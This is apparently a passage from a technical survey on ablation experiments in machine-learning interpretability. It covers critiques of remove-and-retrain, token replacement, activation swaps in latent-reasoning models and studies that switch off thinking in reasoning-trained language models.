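One test of retraining after feature removal used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The test deliberately used the worst possible importance ranking, so the 12 uninformative features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal of the informative ones began.

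### Does retraining answer the right question?

Retraining shows what a network can learn without the missing part, rather than what the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this objection, noting that the score reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to a particular model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises a second problem: the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation marks the outline of a bird, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The second problem doesn't affect Hooker and colleagues' 63.53% result, because they chose which pixels to remove at random.

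Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, either those inputs weren't useful to the model or other inputs carry the same information. They expect to detect such redundancy by removing more of the input until accuracy drops suddenly.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample to the first part of this reply. Suppose an input has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the first. Suppose also that the model being explained relies on the second feature. An accurate explanation marks the second feature, but a model retrained without that feature still has the first and is right every time. A rule that always marks the first feature, whatever the model does, lowers the retrained model's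 accuracy to 50%. The rule therefore gets the better score, although it contains no information about the model.

The same thing happens with photographs. Song and colleagues deleted 90% of each image in a collection of bird pictures and retrained. Accuracy was 62.0% when they deleted scattered random pixels but only 5.3% when they deleted one random rectangle. Neither choice depends on any model, but deleting scattered pixels leaves a coarse version of the whole bird, while deleting a rectangle can hide it. Blurring an explanation makes its marked areas more like solid blocks, and this lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which remove-and-retrain counts as a better score. The blur can't have added information about the model, so a better score isn't enough to show that one explanation describes a model more accurately than another.

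In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question Hooker and colleagues' reason for retraining. They argue that for one trained model, the cause of a drop is not in doubt, because the experimenter replaced some features and the prediction changed. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar is a question about a different model.

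Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the data, its predictions depend heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. They call explanations based on such predictions "socially misaligned". Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter replaces each word with a special mask token to see how the prediction changes. The result depends entirely on how the model classifies the mask token, which the training data never taught it.

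This disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. As Hase and colleagues say, a drop shows that the replacement changed the prediction. Hooker and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the missing information caused the drop, which is what most ablation studies are meant to find out.

Hase and colleagues include removals in the original training. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, with the same label. They train a model on both versions and then explain that same model. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with tokens removed. It also almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods, which were large in ordinarily trained models. In those models, replacing tokens with zero vectors could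 reduce accuracy by 10 points more than replacing them with mask tokens.

After this training, deleting the tokens that an explanation marked as important usually reduced the model's confidence less than it did in ordinary models, by up to 24 points in one comparison. Some of the tokens' apparent importance in ordinary models may therefore have come from unfamiliar inputs. But the new models may also have learned to rely on more words, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The method answers the objection to retraining if people will use the specially trained model itself. If the question is about a model that somebody else has already trained, the specially trained model is still a substitute for it, just as a retrained model would be.

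### Replacing words with plausible words

For a finished language model, an experimenter can instead try to keep the input natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. An explanation method marks the 10% of tokens that matter most to the model under study, and the second model replaces them with words meant to change the first model's answer. If the answer stays the same, they increase the share in steps of 10 points, up to 50%. The best explanation method is the one that needs the fewest replacements.

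They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and one off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. They counted an altered sentence as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of a sample of 200 original sentences. The table gives the results for film reviews when one gradient-based explanation method chose the tokens.

| Replacement | Off-distribution, fine-tuned model | Off-distribution, off-the-shelf model |
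|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia-1.4B | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Editor, GPT-J-6B | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Deleting the tokens | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Hiding the tokens from attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

For the off-the-shelf model, the editors kept more than 90% of the sentences within the normal range, deletion kept about 80%, and each of the other replacements kept less than 20%. The choice of replacement also affected which explanation methods ranked best for this model: the three editors agreed with one another, but the other replacements gave inconsistent results. All the replacements gave similar rankings for the fine-tuned model.

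Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes of style. The fine-tuned model's probabilities may therefore be a poor detector of unusual sentences, so its low figures don't show that it had adapted to damaged text. The agreement between rankings is better evidence that damaged text matters less in that model.

Hase and colleagues recommended mask tokens and hidden tokens as replacements for BERT and a similar model, which were trained to fill in masked words. These two replacements were among the worst for Gemma, which was trained to predict the next word. Whether a replacement is within a model's usual distribution therefore depends on how the model was trained.

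The editor has the same weakness as counterfactual pairs, because it adds evidence for another answer. The test measures how easily new words in the marked places can change the model's answer, rather than how the model would perform with the original words missing. The editor might also find words that trigger a shortcut in the model, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. They tested only classification tasks. On news articles, no explanation method consistently beat a random choice of tokens for the off-the-shelf model.

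### Matching the controls to the claim

The right controls depend on whether the claim is about the original network, what that network could do after a change, or the information in its input.

| Claim | Suitable controls | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The component carries information that separates two kinds of input | Counterfactual pairs in both directions, plus random components of the same type and depth | Other components may carry the same information |
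| The component does this job in normal use | The controls above, plus small changes in dose, a distance check with a cut-off from natural data, and a check for newly active units | The network may behave differently in contexts nobody tested |
| This network can do the task without the component | A small drop under optimal ablation | The network may use the component anyway |
| The remaining input is enough for the task | High accuracy after retraining on random removals | The original network may be unable to use what remains |
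| This model relies on certain words | Training with random removals, then testing that same model | The result may not apply to a model trained normally |

Comparing an ordinary network with one retrained on the ablated input can narrow down the cause of a drop in performance. If only the ordinary network fails, the remaining input was sufficient for the task, and the failure came from how that network had learned to use its input. It may have relied on the missing part, or the replacement may have caused errors of its own. Trying a more natural replacement can help distinguish these. If both networks fail, the missing information is a likely cause, provided the retrained network had enough data and training to learn the task from what was left.

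## What do ablations show about models that reason in hidden vectors?

Some language models reason by feeding vectors back into themselves instead of writing a chain of thought in tokens. Each vector is called a latent thought, and only the answer appears as text. Because latent thoughts are activations, removing this kind of reasoning is an activation ablation. An experimenter can drop the latent thoughts or replace them with zeros, averages or the thoughts from another question.

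### How latent thoughts work

An ordinary language model picks a token, then takes that token's vector as its next input. Coconut, the best-known latent reasoning method, uses the final hidden state instead. CODI does the same but first passes the state through a small extra network. In both methods, a special token starts the reasoning, the model processes a fixed number of these vectors (often six), called latent thoughts, and another special token marks the return to ordinary text.

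Coconut and CODI both train on written reasoning. Coconut starts with full written chains and replaces the steps one by one with latent thoughts until no written steps remain. CODI trains one model to reason both in words and in latent thoughts, and pushes its hidden states at positions near the answer to be similar in the two cases.

Most of the experiments use three datasets. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic word problems, and ProsQA and PrOntoQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA puzzle might state that Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. PrOntoQA asks whether a statement is true or false.

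### Stopping the reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B. They stopped the reasoning after zero to five of the six latent thoughts and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning before their answers settled. On GSM8k-Aug, every latent model needed at least some of its thoughts.

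On the logic puzzles, stopping the hidden reasoning early hardly changed the answers, even though neither training method includes answering with no reasoning at all. This is good evidence that the models don't need the hidden reasoning for these puzzles. On arithmetic, the answers did change, but this could be either because the models lost reasoning they needed or because they weren't trained for the early stop.

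In a second experiment, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained new models to answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in latent thoughts, so direct answers were no longer off-distribution. On the logic puzzles, the scores for direct answers were within 0.4 points of those for answers after latent thoughts. On GSM8k-Aug, leaving out the latent thoughts lowered the score by 5.9 points for the CODI version of GPT-2 and by 0.9 for the Coconut version of Llama, while the other two models did slightly better without them.

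Separately trained models give a very different impression. On GSM8k-Aug, the original CODI Llama scored 56.0%, while a Llama trained only to answer directly scored 30.1%. Most of that difference may come from CODI's training on written reasoning steps rather than from the latent thoughts it uses when answering. However, the three-mode models differ from the original CODI model, and learning to answer directly may have made them rely less on latent thoughts.

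### When removing the thoughts does harm

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, also found that latent thoughts made little difference on ProsQA. They fine-tuned four existing language models with Coconut, and removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 point. The drops were much larger in small transformers that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task. The table shows the results for two-layer models, where width is the number of entries in the residual stream at each position.

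| Width | Accuracy with thoughts (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 2.6 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 60.6 | 6.5 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 27.2 | 48.2 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 57.8 | 33.8 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 32.0 | 64.7 |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the wider models use their thoughts. They also projected each thought onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it most resembled. In a model trained from scratch, the intermediate thoughts gave the most weight to the correct next category in the chain and some weight to the alternatives, as one would expect if the model were working through the puzzle.

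The drop in accuracy without thoughts is a poor measure of how much the thoughts contribute. Doubling the width from 128 to 256 lowers accuracy without thoughts from 60.6% to 27.2%, even though a larger network shouldn't be less capable of solving the puzzle directly. If the wider model had matched the narrower one without thoughts, its drop would have been 14.8 points instead of 48.2.

These models were trained to name the first category in the chain after one thought, the second after two, and so on. They never learned to give the final answer before the first thought, so part of the drop may come from forcing them to do something they weren't trained to do.

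The 6.5-point difference at width 128 is hard to interpret too, because that model had barely learned the task and had little accuracy that could depend on the thoughts. Results also varied considerably between training runs. At width 768, the difference had a standard deviation of 9.0 points over three runs with two layers, and 23.7 points with four.

### The twin test

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, use a form of counterfactual ablation. They insert activations from the model's reasoning about a slightly different question, which lets them predict a particular new answer rather than just a drop in accuracy.

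Suppose the original question says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 21. The question's twin says that Ann is 8, which makes the answer 19. The experimenters run the model on the twin and save its latent thought, then run it on the original question with the saved thought in place of its own. The model has followed the saved thought if it answers 19, and the original question if it answers 21.

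Each pair consists of a question and a twin with one number changed. That number occurs only once in the question and enters a single step of the solution. A twin is discarded if its new number or its answer appears in the original solution, or if any step no longer gives a whole number. These rules leave 824 pairs from the test questions of GSM8K, the set of school maths problems on which GSM8k-Aug is based.

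The test covered Coconut, CODI and two methods that work on a whole block of vectors at once, PCCoT and FLaRe. PCCoT refines its block over a few rounds. FLaRe, Ouali and colleagues' own method, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a compressed code for a chain of reasoning. The same model then reads this code to answer. The second of FLaRe's two training stages uses the model's own thoughts that led to correct answers. For comparison, a model that reasons in words received the correct written steps for the twin.

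| Model | Follows the thought (%) | Follows, when both questions are otherwise answered correctly (%) | Keeps the original answer (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 39.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 | 51.6 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 37.3 | 76.1 | 15.0 | 47.7 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 68.4 | 19.8 | 48.4 |
| PCCoT | 27.7 | 62.3 | 20.8 | 51.6 |
| Coconut | 7.3 | 19.2 | 29.5 | 63.2 |

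The overall rates in the first column make latent reasoning look worse than it is. The written steps were correct by construction, but the latent models had to produce their own thoughts about the twin and often got the twin wrong. A model that follows a mistaken thought can't give the right answer to the twin. In at least 96% of the cases where FLaRe gave neither answer, it also got the twin wrong when nothing was swapped.

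The second column avoids this problem by counting only pairs where the model answers both questions correctly on its own. On these pairs, written reasoning and FLaRe's first stage are fairly close, and Coconut still follows its thought in only a fifth of cases. But each model solves different questions, so the pairs differ between models. Ouali and colleagues were also evaluating their own method.

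### Why a predicted answer is stronger evidence

Almost any damage can lower a model's accuracy, and a damaged model could give many different wrong answers about Ann's brother. The twin test predicts a specific one, 19, which a confused model would rarely give by chance. If the model's answers often match the twin's, the inserted thought must have carried information about the twin.

The replacement is also more natural than a vector of zeros, because the same model produced it while answering an almost identical question. Pairing it with the original question is still unusual, since the question gives one age and the thought reflects another. That conflict might explain why a model fails to follow the thought, but it can't easily explain why the model gives exactly the twin's answer. A high rate in the twin test is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. Very low rates are also harder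 to distinguish from coincidence, because the twin's answer is often close to the original and a disrupted model could give it by making a small error.

Ouali and colleagues also tried more conventional replacements in FLaRe, which show how much the twin test adds.

| What the model reads | Accuracy, stage 1 (%) | Accuracy, stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thought | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| The mean thought | 47.4 | 47.3 |
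| No thought | 40.6 | 39.3 |
| Another question's thought | 5.9 | 21.6 |

In the last three conditions, the model receives no thought about the current question. By Li and Janson's argument, losing that information therefore accounts for at most the smallest of the three drops, which is 7.9 points in stage 1. Substituting another question's thought causes a drop of 49.4 points, so at least 41.5 of those points must come from misleading the model.

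The stage 1 model follows the inserted thought in 91.4% of the pairs it can otherwise solve, so it usually goes by the thought when it has one. It can also often work out an answer from the question alone, which is why the mean-thought result by itself might suggest that the model hardly uses its thoughts.

Even when a model's answer follows the thought, the thought may not contain a chain of reasoning. A model would also pass the twin test if it worked out the final answer while reading the question and stored it in the thought. Ouali and colleagues looked for intermediate steps by decoding FLaRe's thoughts into written calculations. When the answer followed the twin, the decoded thought contained the twin's values in over 90% of cases. The figure was about 40% for CODI and PCCoT, whose thoughts they could only project onto the vocabulary.

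### Following the thoughts through training

All of these tests use finished models. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) repeated ablations at many points during training. They replaced every latent thought with zeros, the average thought at the same position, or random noise of the same length as the original vector.

On ProsQA, Coconut's thoughts mattered less as training went on. In GPT-2, noise changed 13.9% of answers after 6 epochs (passes through the training data), 3.8% after 20 and none after 48. The researchers also edited one sentence in each puzzle so that the other answer became correct. Between epochs 11 and 20, the model's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Among the original puzzles it solved, the share where it switched to the new correct answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

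The sharpest fall came at epoch 16, when training replaced a third written step with a latent thought. Postponing this change by six epochs delayed the fall by six epochs, which is good evidence that the change caused it.

The pattern was different for arithmetic. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the same GSM8K problems, one with two answer options and one where the model had to produce the number. During training, the share of answers that noise changed fell from 31.6% to 10.1% in the two-option version but rose from 64.1% to 87.4% in the open version. Changes are easier to detect in the open version, because a random choice between two options matches the original answer half the time. That may explain part of the gap between the two versions, but not why their trends went in opposite directions. Swapping in thoughts from other questions gave the same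 two trends.

The replacement value mattered greatly in the CODI version of Llama-1B. At the end of training on ProsQA, replacing the thoughts with zeros changed 36.91% of its answers, while noise changed 1.40% and the mean thought 0.39%. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the thoughts affected more than a third of the answers. Random noise preserves neither the information in a thought nor its average, so zeros probably changed so many answers because the vector had no length, not because the information was lost.

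### What an unchanged answer leaves open

If replacing the thoughts changes nothing, the model may not be using them, or may be getting the same information by another route. Jin and colleagues swapped thoughts between original and edited ProsQA puzzles at three points in Coconut's training. Replacing all the thoughts changed only 2 of 2,430 answers. But at the earliest point, the model still answered both versions correctly in 220 of the 405 pairs, so information about the edit was reaching the answer, though not mainly through the thoughts. The model still had the question in its input, and at that stage it also wrote some of its reasoning in words.

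Even when all the reasoning is latent, a model may recover what an experimenter removes by replacing a latent thought. The replacement changes the vector that enters the network at one position, but the layers at that position still run and their attention heads can still read the question, so the model keeps its extra computation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early stop prevents this kind of recovery by removing the positions altogether, and the answers to the logic puzzles still hardly changed.

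The remaining possibility is that the model does the whole task while it reads the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found evidence of such a shortcut in fine-tuned Coconut models, where the final answer dominated the projected thoughts from the start, with no sign of progress through the chain. They acknowledge that the models might have learned to do the intermediate steps inside their layers, which removing the thoughts would not reveal.

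An unchanged average can also hide a few questions on which the thoughts matter. In one fine-tuned Coconut model, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 of 500 ProsQA questions that the model answered correctly with its thoughts and incorrectly without them.

Finding information in the thoughts also doesn't establish that the model uses it. On the twin pairs where the changed number affects an intermediate result, the twin's values appeared in Coconut's thoughts 45% of the time, but its answers followed the twin only 9% of the time. Much of the information in those thoughts apparently had no effect on the answer.

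## What do reasoning-trained models do when thinking is switched off?

When a model reasons in words, experimenters remove the reasoning by changing text instead of activations. The changed text may be as unfamiliar to the model as ablated activations are, and the model can write the missing reasoning elsewhere in its reply.

### How experimenters switch thinking off

The simplest way to switch off thinking is to tell the model in the user's message not to reason. Lei and colleagues used "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning", and also a milder version that allowed a short lead-in but no explanation.

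Other experimenters supply the think block themselves. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He et al., 2025) uses a dummy sentence, and *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) leaves the block empty.

A hybrid model is trained on many examples of direct answers paired with a no-thinking signal, which the user gives by adding a short control word to the question or changing a setting. In Qwen3's no-thinking mode, the think block is still there, but *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* notes that it contains only line breaks.

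| Method | What the model continues from | Did the model meet this in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The question and a request to answer without reasoning | Probably similar requests, but a model trained only to think would normally still have written a think block |
| Dummy sentence | The question, the marker that opens the think block, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the closing marker | Unlikely for a model trained only to think |
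| Empty block | The question, the opening marker and the closing marker | Yes for a hybrid model like Qwen3, probably not for a model trained only to think |
| Trained mode | The question with a control word or setting, usually followed by an empty block | Yes |

Studies often combine these methods. Lei and colleagues gave their instructions with the model's own thinking switch already off. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined the dummy sentence with a request to put the answer straight after the words "The final answer is".

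There is some direct evidence of how unfamiliar these prompts are. *AdaptThink* found that two small models that had learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1 had about zero probability of closing the think block immediately. By contrast, QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, always ranked the closing marker as the most likely next token after the dummy sentence. The marker's average probability was between 70% and 78%, depending on what the model went on to do. These are different models, so the figures don't show that the dummy sentence is the better method, and the sentence itself may still be unusual.

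The text after the block is more familiar to the model, because it is the same written-out solution that normally follows the thinking. As with some patched activations, ordinary parts appear in an unusual combination. A reasoning-trained model's no-thinking answer will often contain worked steps, because it learned to write them there during training.

### Results with a dummy sentence

Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used seven benchmarks: the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 mathematics competitions, the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, the programming test LiveCodeBench, and the formal-proof sets MiniF2F and ProofNet.

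They scored the model with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If the experimenter draws $n$ answers and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 20% but pass@5 is 78%. A high score at large $k$ therefore shows only that the model can sometimes find the answer.

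On the formal proofs, the model did about equally well with and without thinking at every $k$, although it used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens without thinking. On the other benchmarks, it did worse without thinking at $k = 1$, but the gap narrowed as $k$ grew and closed by the largest $k$ tested (16 or 64, depending on the benchmark).

Ma and colleagues then gave both modes the same token limit. When the model reached the limit, they closed the think block if it was still open and made the model give a final answer. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better at $k = 1$, but no-thinking did better from $k = 2$ onward. On LiveCodeBench, however, thinking did better even at low limits, probably because switching it off hardly shortened the replies.

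The table compares pass@k over all the samples drawn with the accuracy of a majority vote among the same samples.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Pass@k, thinking (%) | Pass@k, no thinking (%) | Vote, thinking (%) | Vote, no thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 40.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

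The advantage of no-thinking is smaller when the answer depends on agreement among samples. On AIME 2025, it shrinks from 13.7 percentage points to 3.3, which is one problem out of 30.

These results are good evidence that the model can solve many hard problems without its usual think block. They are weaker evidence that thinking doesn't help, because a low token limit severely handicaps a model trained to think at length. Many of the thinking answers at 700 tokens must have been forced answers, which have their own problems. The comparison without a limit is a fairer test of thinking, and in that comparison the model did better with thinking at $k = 1$ on five of the seven benchmarks.

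### Easy and hard problems

*AdaptThink* allowed about 16,000 tokens per response, so few answers should have been cut short. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, 16 times with thinking and 16 times with an empty think block. Accuracy was similar in both modes on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, and slightly higher without thinking on the easiest level. Thinking helped notably only on the harder problems.

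The thinking block was empty for every problem, so if the empty block alone badly disrupted the model, accuracy should have fallen on easy problems too. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop on hard problems. But a mild disturbance might not affect a two-step solution and still ruin a twenty-step one, so the result doesn't rule out some effect from the empty block being unfamiliar to the model.

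How hard a problem is also depends on the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did clearly worse without thinking even on GSM8K's grade-school math problems.

| Benchmark | Thinking: accuracy (%) | Thinking: tokens | Empty block: accuracy (%) | Empty block: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 978 | 69.8 | 280 |
| MATH500 | 80.6 | 4,887 | 67.2 | 658 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 12,073 | 14.0 | 2,190 |

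Even with an empty block, the average reply was 2,190 tokens long, although an AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits. The table therefore compares long reasoning followed by a written solution with a written solution alone. Neither column shows how well the model would do if it had to give the number immediately.

### When the model starts thinking again

A reasoning-trained model may also keep reasoning after the think block has closed. Zhu and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the dummy sentence on two benchmarks and sorted its replies by hand into three groups. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it resumed reasoning, then wrote another closing marker before answering. In the third, it resumed reasoning but never wrote another closing marker, so the reasoning became part of the answer.

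| What the model did | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 71.9 | 23.6 |
| Resumed thinking and closed the block again | 22.4 | 75.8 |
| Reasoned inside the answer | 5.7 | 0.6 |

On MATH500, the model resumed thinking in more than three quarters of its replies in the "no-thinking" condition. Zhu and colleagues found that direct answers were less accurate than the model's normal replies, while the replies in which it resumed thinking were as accurate as normal ones and still shorter.

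Before QwQ-32B wrote the first word of its reply, its internal state differed depending on whether it went on to answer directly or resume thinking. The attention activations for the two groups became much easier to tell apart from around layer 5 of 64. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that early internal states help determine whether the model will think. The difference may partly reflect the questions, since harder questions probably produce different activations whatever the model does next. In either case, the split isn't random, so the questions that get direct answers are not a representative sample of the benchmark.

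Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which distilled models, which are trained on another model's reasoning, consistently skipped thinking when prompted. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is one example. The contrast with models trained by reinforcement learning may be less sharp, however. *When to Continue Thinking* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used two smaller distilled models and reports that replies resumed reasoning after a dummy sentence 9.4% of the time on MATH500 and 42.6% of the time on AIME 2024.

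They also measured how much the resumed reasoning contributed. With 256 answers per problem, average pass@256 over four benchmarks was 86.4% with thinking and 85.0% without, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that the gap closes at large $k$. But when they discarded every no-thinking reply that had resumed reasoning, the no-thinking average fell to 75.0%. On AIME 2024 it fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, or from 22 of the 30 problems to 14. The model had solved the other eight only in replies where it resumed reasoning.

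Some of the fall must come from having fewer attempts, since discarding replies leaves about 147 per problem on average for AIME 2024, and probably fewer on the hardest problems. Still, replies that did contain thinking may account for a substantial part of the success of "no thinking" at large $k$. Switching thinking off lowered the AIME 2024 score by 16.9 points at $k = 1$, where the model has only one chance to resume thinking, compared with 3.4 points at $k = 256$.

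### No-thinking mode in hybrid models

Hybrid models are trained to answer in no-thinking mode, so the prompt isn't unfamiliar to them, but they don't reliably stop reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
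|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,394 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 30.2%, 775 tokens |

Qwen3-8B scored 39 points lower on AIME 2024 with thinking switched off, but it still wrote more than a third as much text as it did with thinking on. The think block was empty, and the model did its working in the answer instead. In one example, it wrote numbered steps, interrupted itself with "Wait", said something was wrong, and finally gave an incorrect answer.

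The researchers also used another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to check replies from three sizes of Qwen3. It detected reasoning outside the think block in 92–100% of the no-thinking replies, depending on the model size and benchmark.

Some of this may not be "thinking leakage". In the example with "Wait", the prompt asked the model to "reason step by step", which partly explains why the reply contained steps. The judge's category also covered any chain of thought in the visible answer, which would include an ordinary worked solution. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" are a more specific sign of the searching style that models use in a think block. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote these words 12,184 times with thinking and 184 times without. By this measure, the searching style almost disappeared, but the output was still about a third as long. Most of the no-thinking text was therefore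 probably straightforward working, with occasional self-correction.

Qwen3-8B is newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and also differs from it in other ways, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of Qwen3-8B's higher accuracy comes from the extra text. Wang and colleagues therefore trained three versions of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 examples each. They trained one only on answers with thinking, one only on answers without it, and a hybrid on both. The table gives the results on MATH500.

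| Version | Thinking: accuracy (%) | No thinking: accuracy (%) | No thinking: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to think | 86.7 | – | – |
| Trained only to answer without thinking | – | 53.1 | 430 |
| Hybrid | 86.1 | 77.4 | 2,971 |

Testing only the hybrid model would suggest that thinking adds 8.7 points, but comparing the two single-mode models gives 33.6 points, almost four times as much. The hybrid's no-thinking replies were about seven times as long as those of the model that never learned to think, and they contained 64,622 reflection words, while the other model's replies contained none. Thinking leakage probably accounts for much of the difference between the two estimates, but some of it may come from mathematics that the hybrid learned from the thinking examples and could use in a short answer.

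The leak also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, the same hybrid wrote only 854 tokens with thinking switched off, used a single reflection word, and scored 5.0%.

### Can training or architecture separate the modes?

Wang and colleagues looked for training choices that make no-thinking replies shorter without making them less accurate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and found four that helped:

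- More data. No-thinking replies became much shorter as the training set grew from 20,000 to 140,000 examples, while accuracy in that mode stayed fairly stable.
- Different questions for the two modes. Giving each question both a thinking answer and a direct answer led to longer no-thinking replies than using separate questions.
- A moderately larger share of direct answers.
- Training on thinking first, then on a mixture. With 20,000 examples, this cut the average no-thinking reply on MATH500 to 870 tokens, compared with 2,214 when the two kinds of example were mixed from the start.

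A recipe based on these findings cut no-thinking replies on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking examples dominate mixed training and keep the model from properly learning the concise style, but say they haven't tested this directly. Further training can also create leakage in a model that had little before.

In *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers changed the network itself, giving every layer two MLP blocks, one for thinking and one for no-thinking. The control word in the prompt determines which set the model uses for the whole reply. The two modes share attention and everything else. During training, thinking examples never change the no-thinking MLP blocks, and vice versa.

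The researchers compared this design with their earlier recipe, using the same starting model and data. In no-thinking mode on AIME 2024, the new version built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 4,101 tokens per reply, compared with 8,665 under the earlier recipe. Reflection words fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per reply, and accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. With thinking on, accuracy was about the same for both.

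The separation is clearly better, but 4,101 tokens is still a long reply. The direct answers used for training came from a larger model and had passed a filter for reflection words, so the new model may have learned to avoid those words more thoroughly than it learned to avoid working through the problem. In a version built from Qwen2.5-7B, reflection words on GPQA fell from 3.22 per reply to zero, but replies grew from 2,910 to 3,857 tokens.

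*Path-Lock Expert* also shows that the label "non-thinking" can mean little. Its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is a non-thinking release, yet it averaged 9,932 tokens per reply on AIME 2024 and scored 63.3%. The hybrid Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% with thinking on and 23.3% with it off. Thinking therefore appears to add about 5 points if the baseline is the non-thinking release and about 45 if it is the hybrid with thinking off. Neither figure isolates the effect of thinking, because the two models were trained differently after their initial stage.

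### The question matters as much as the switch

Whether a model stops reasoning also depends on the kind of answer a question asks for. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two ways. One version proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and the other asked for the number without giving options. Qwen3-32B then answered all three versions with thinking switched off.

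| Form of the question | Accuracy (%) | Replies with only an answer (%) | Replies with explicit inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78.9 | 62.5 | 36.9 |
| Multiple choice | 77.8 | 10.5 | 87.0 |
| Open | 52.6 | 0.0 | 90.1 |

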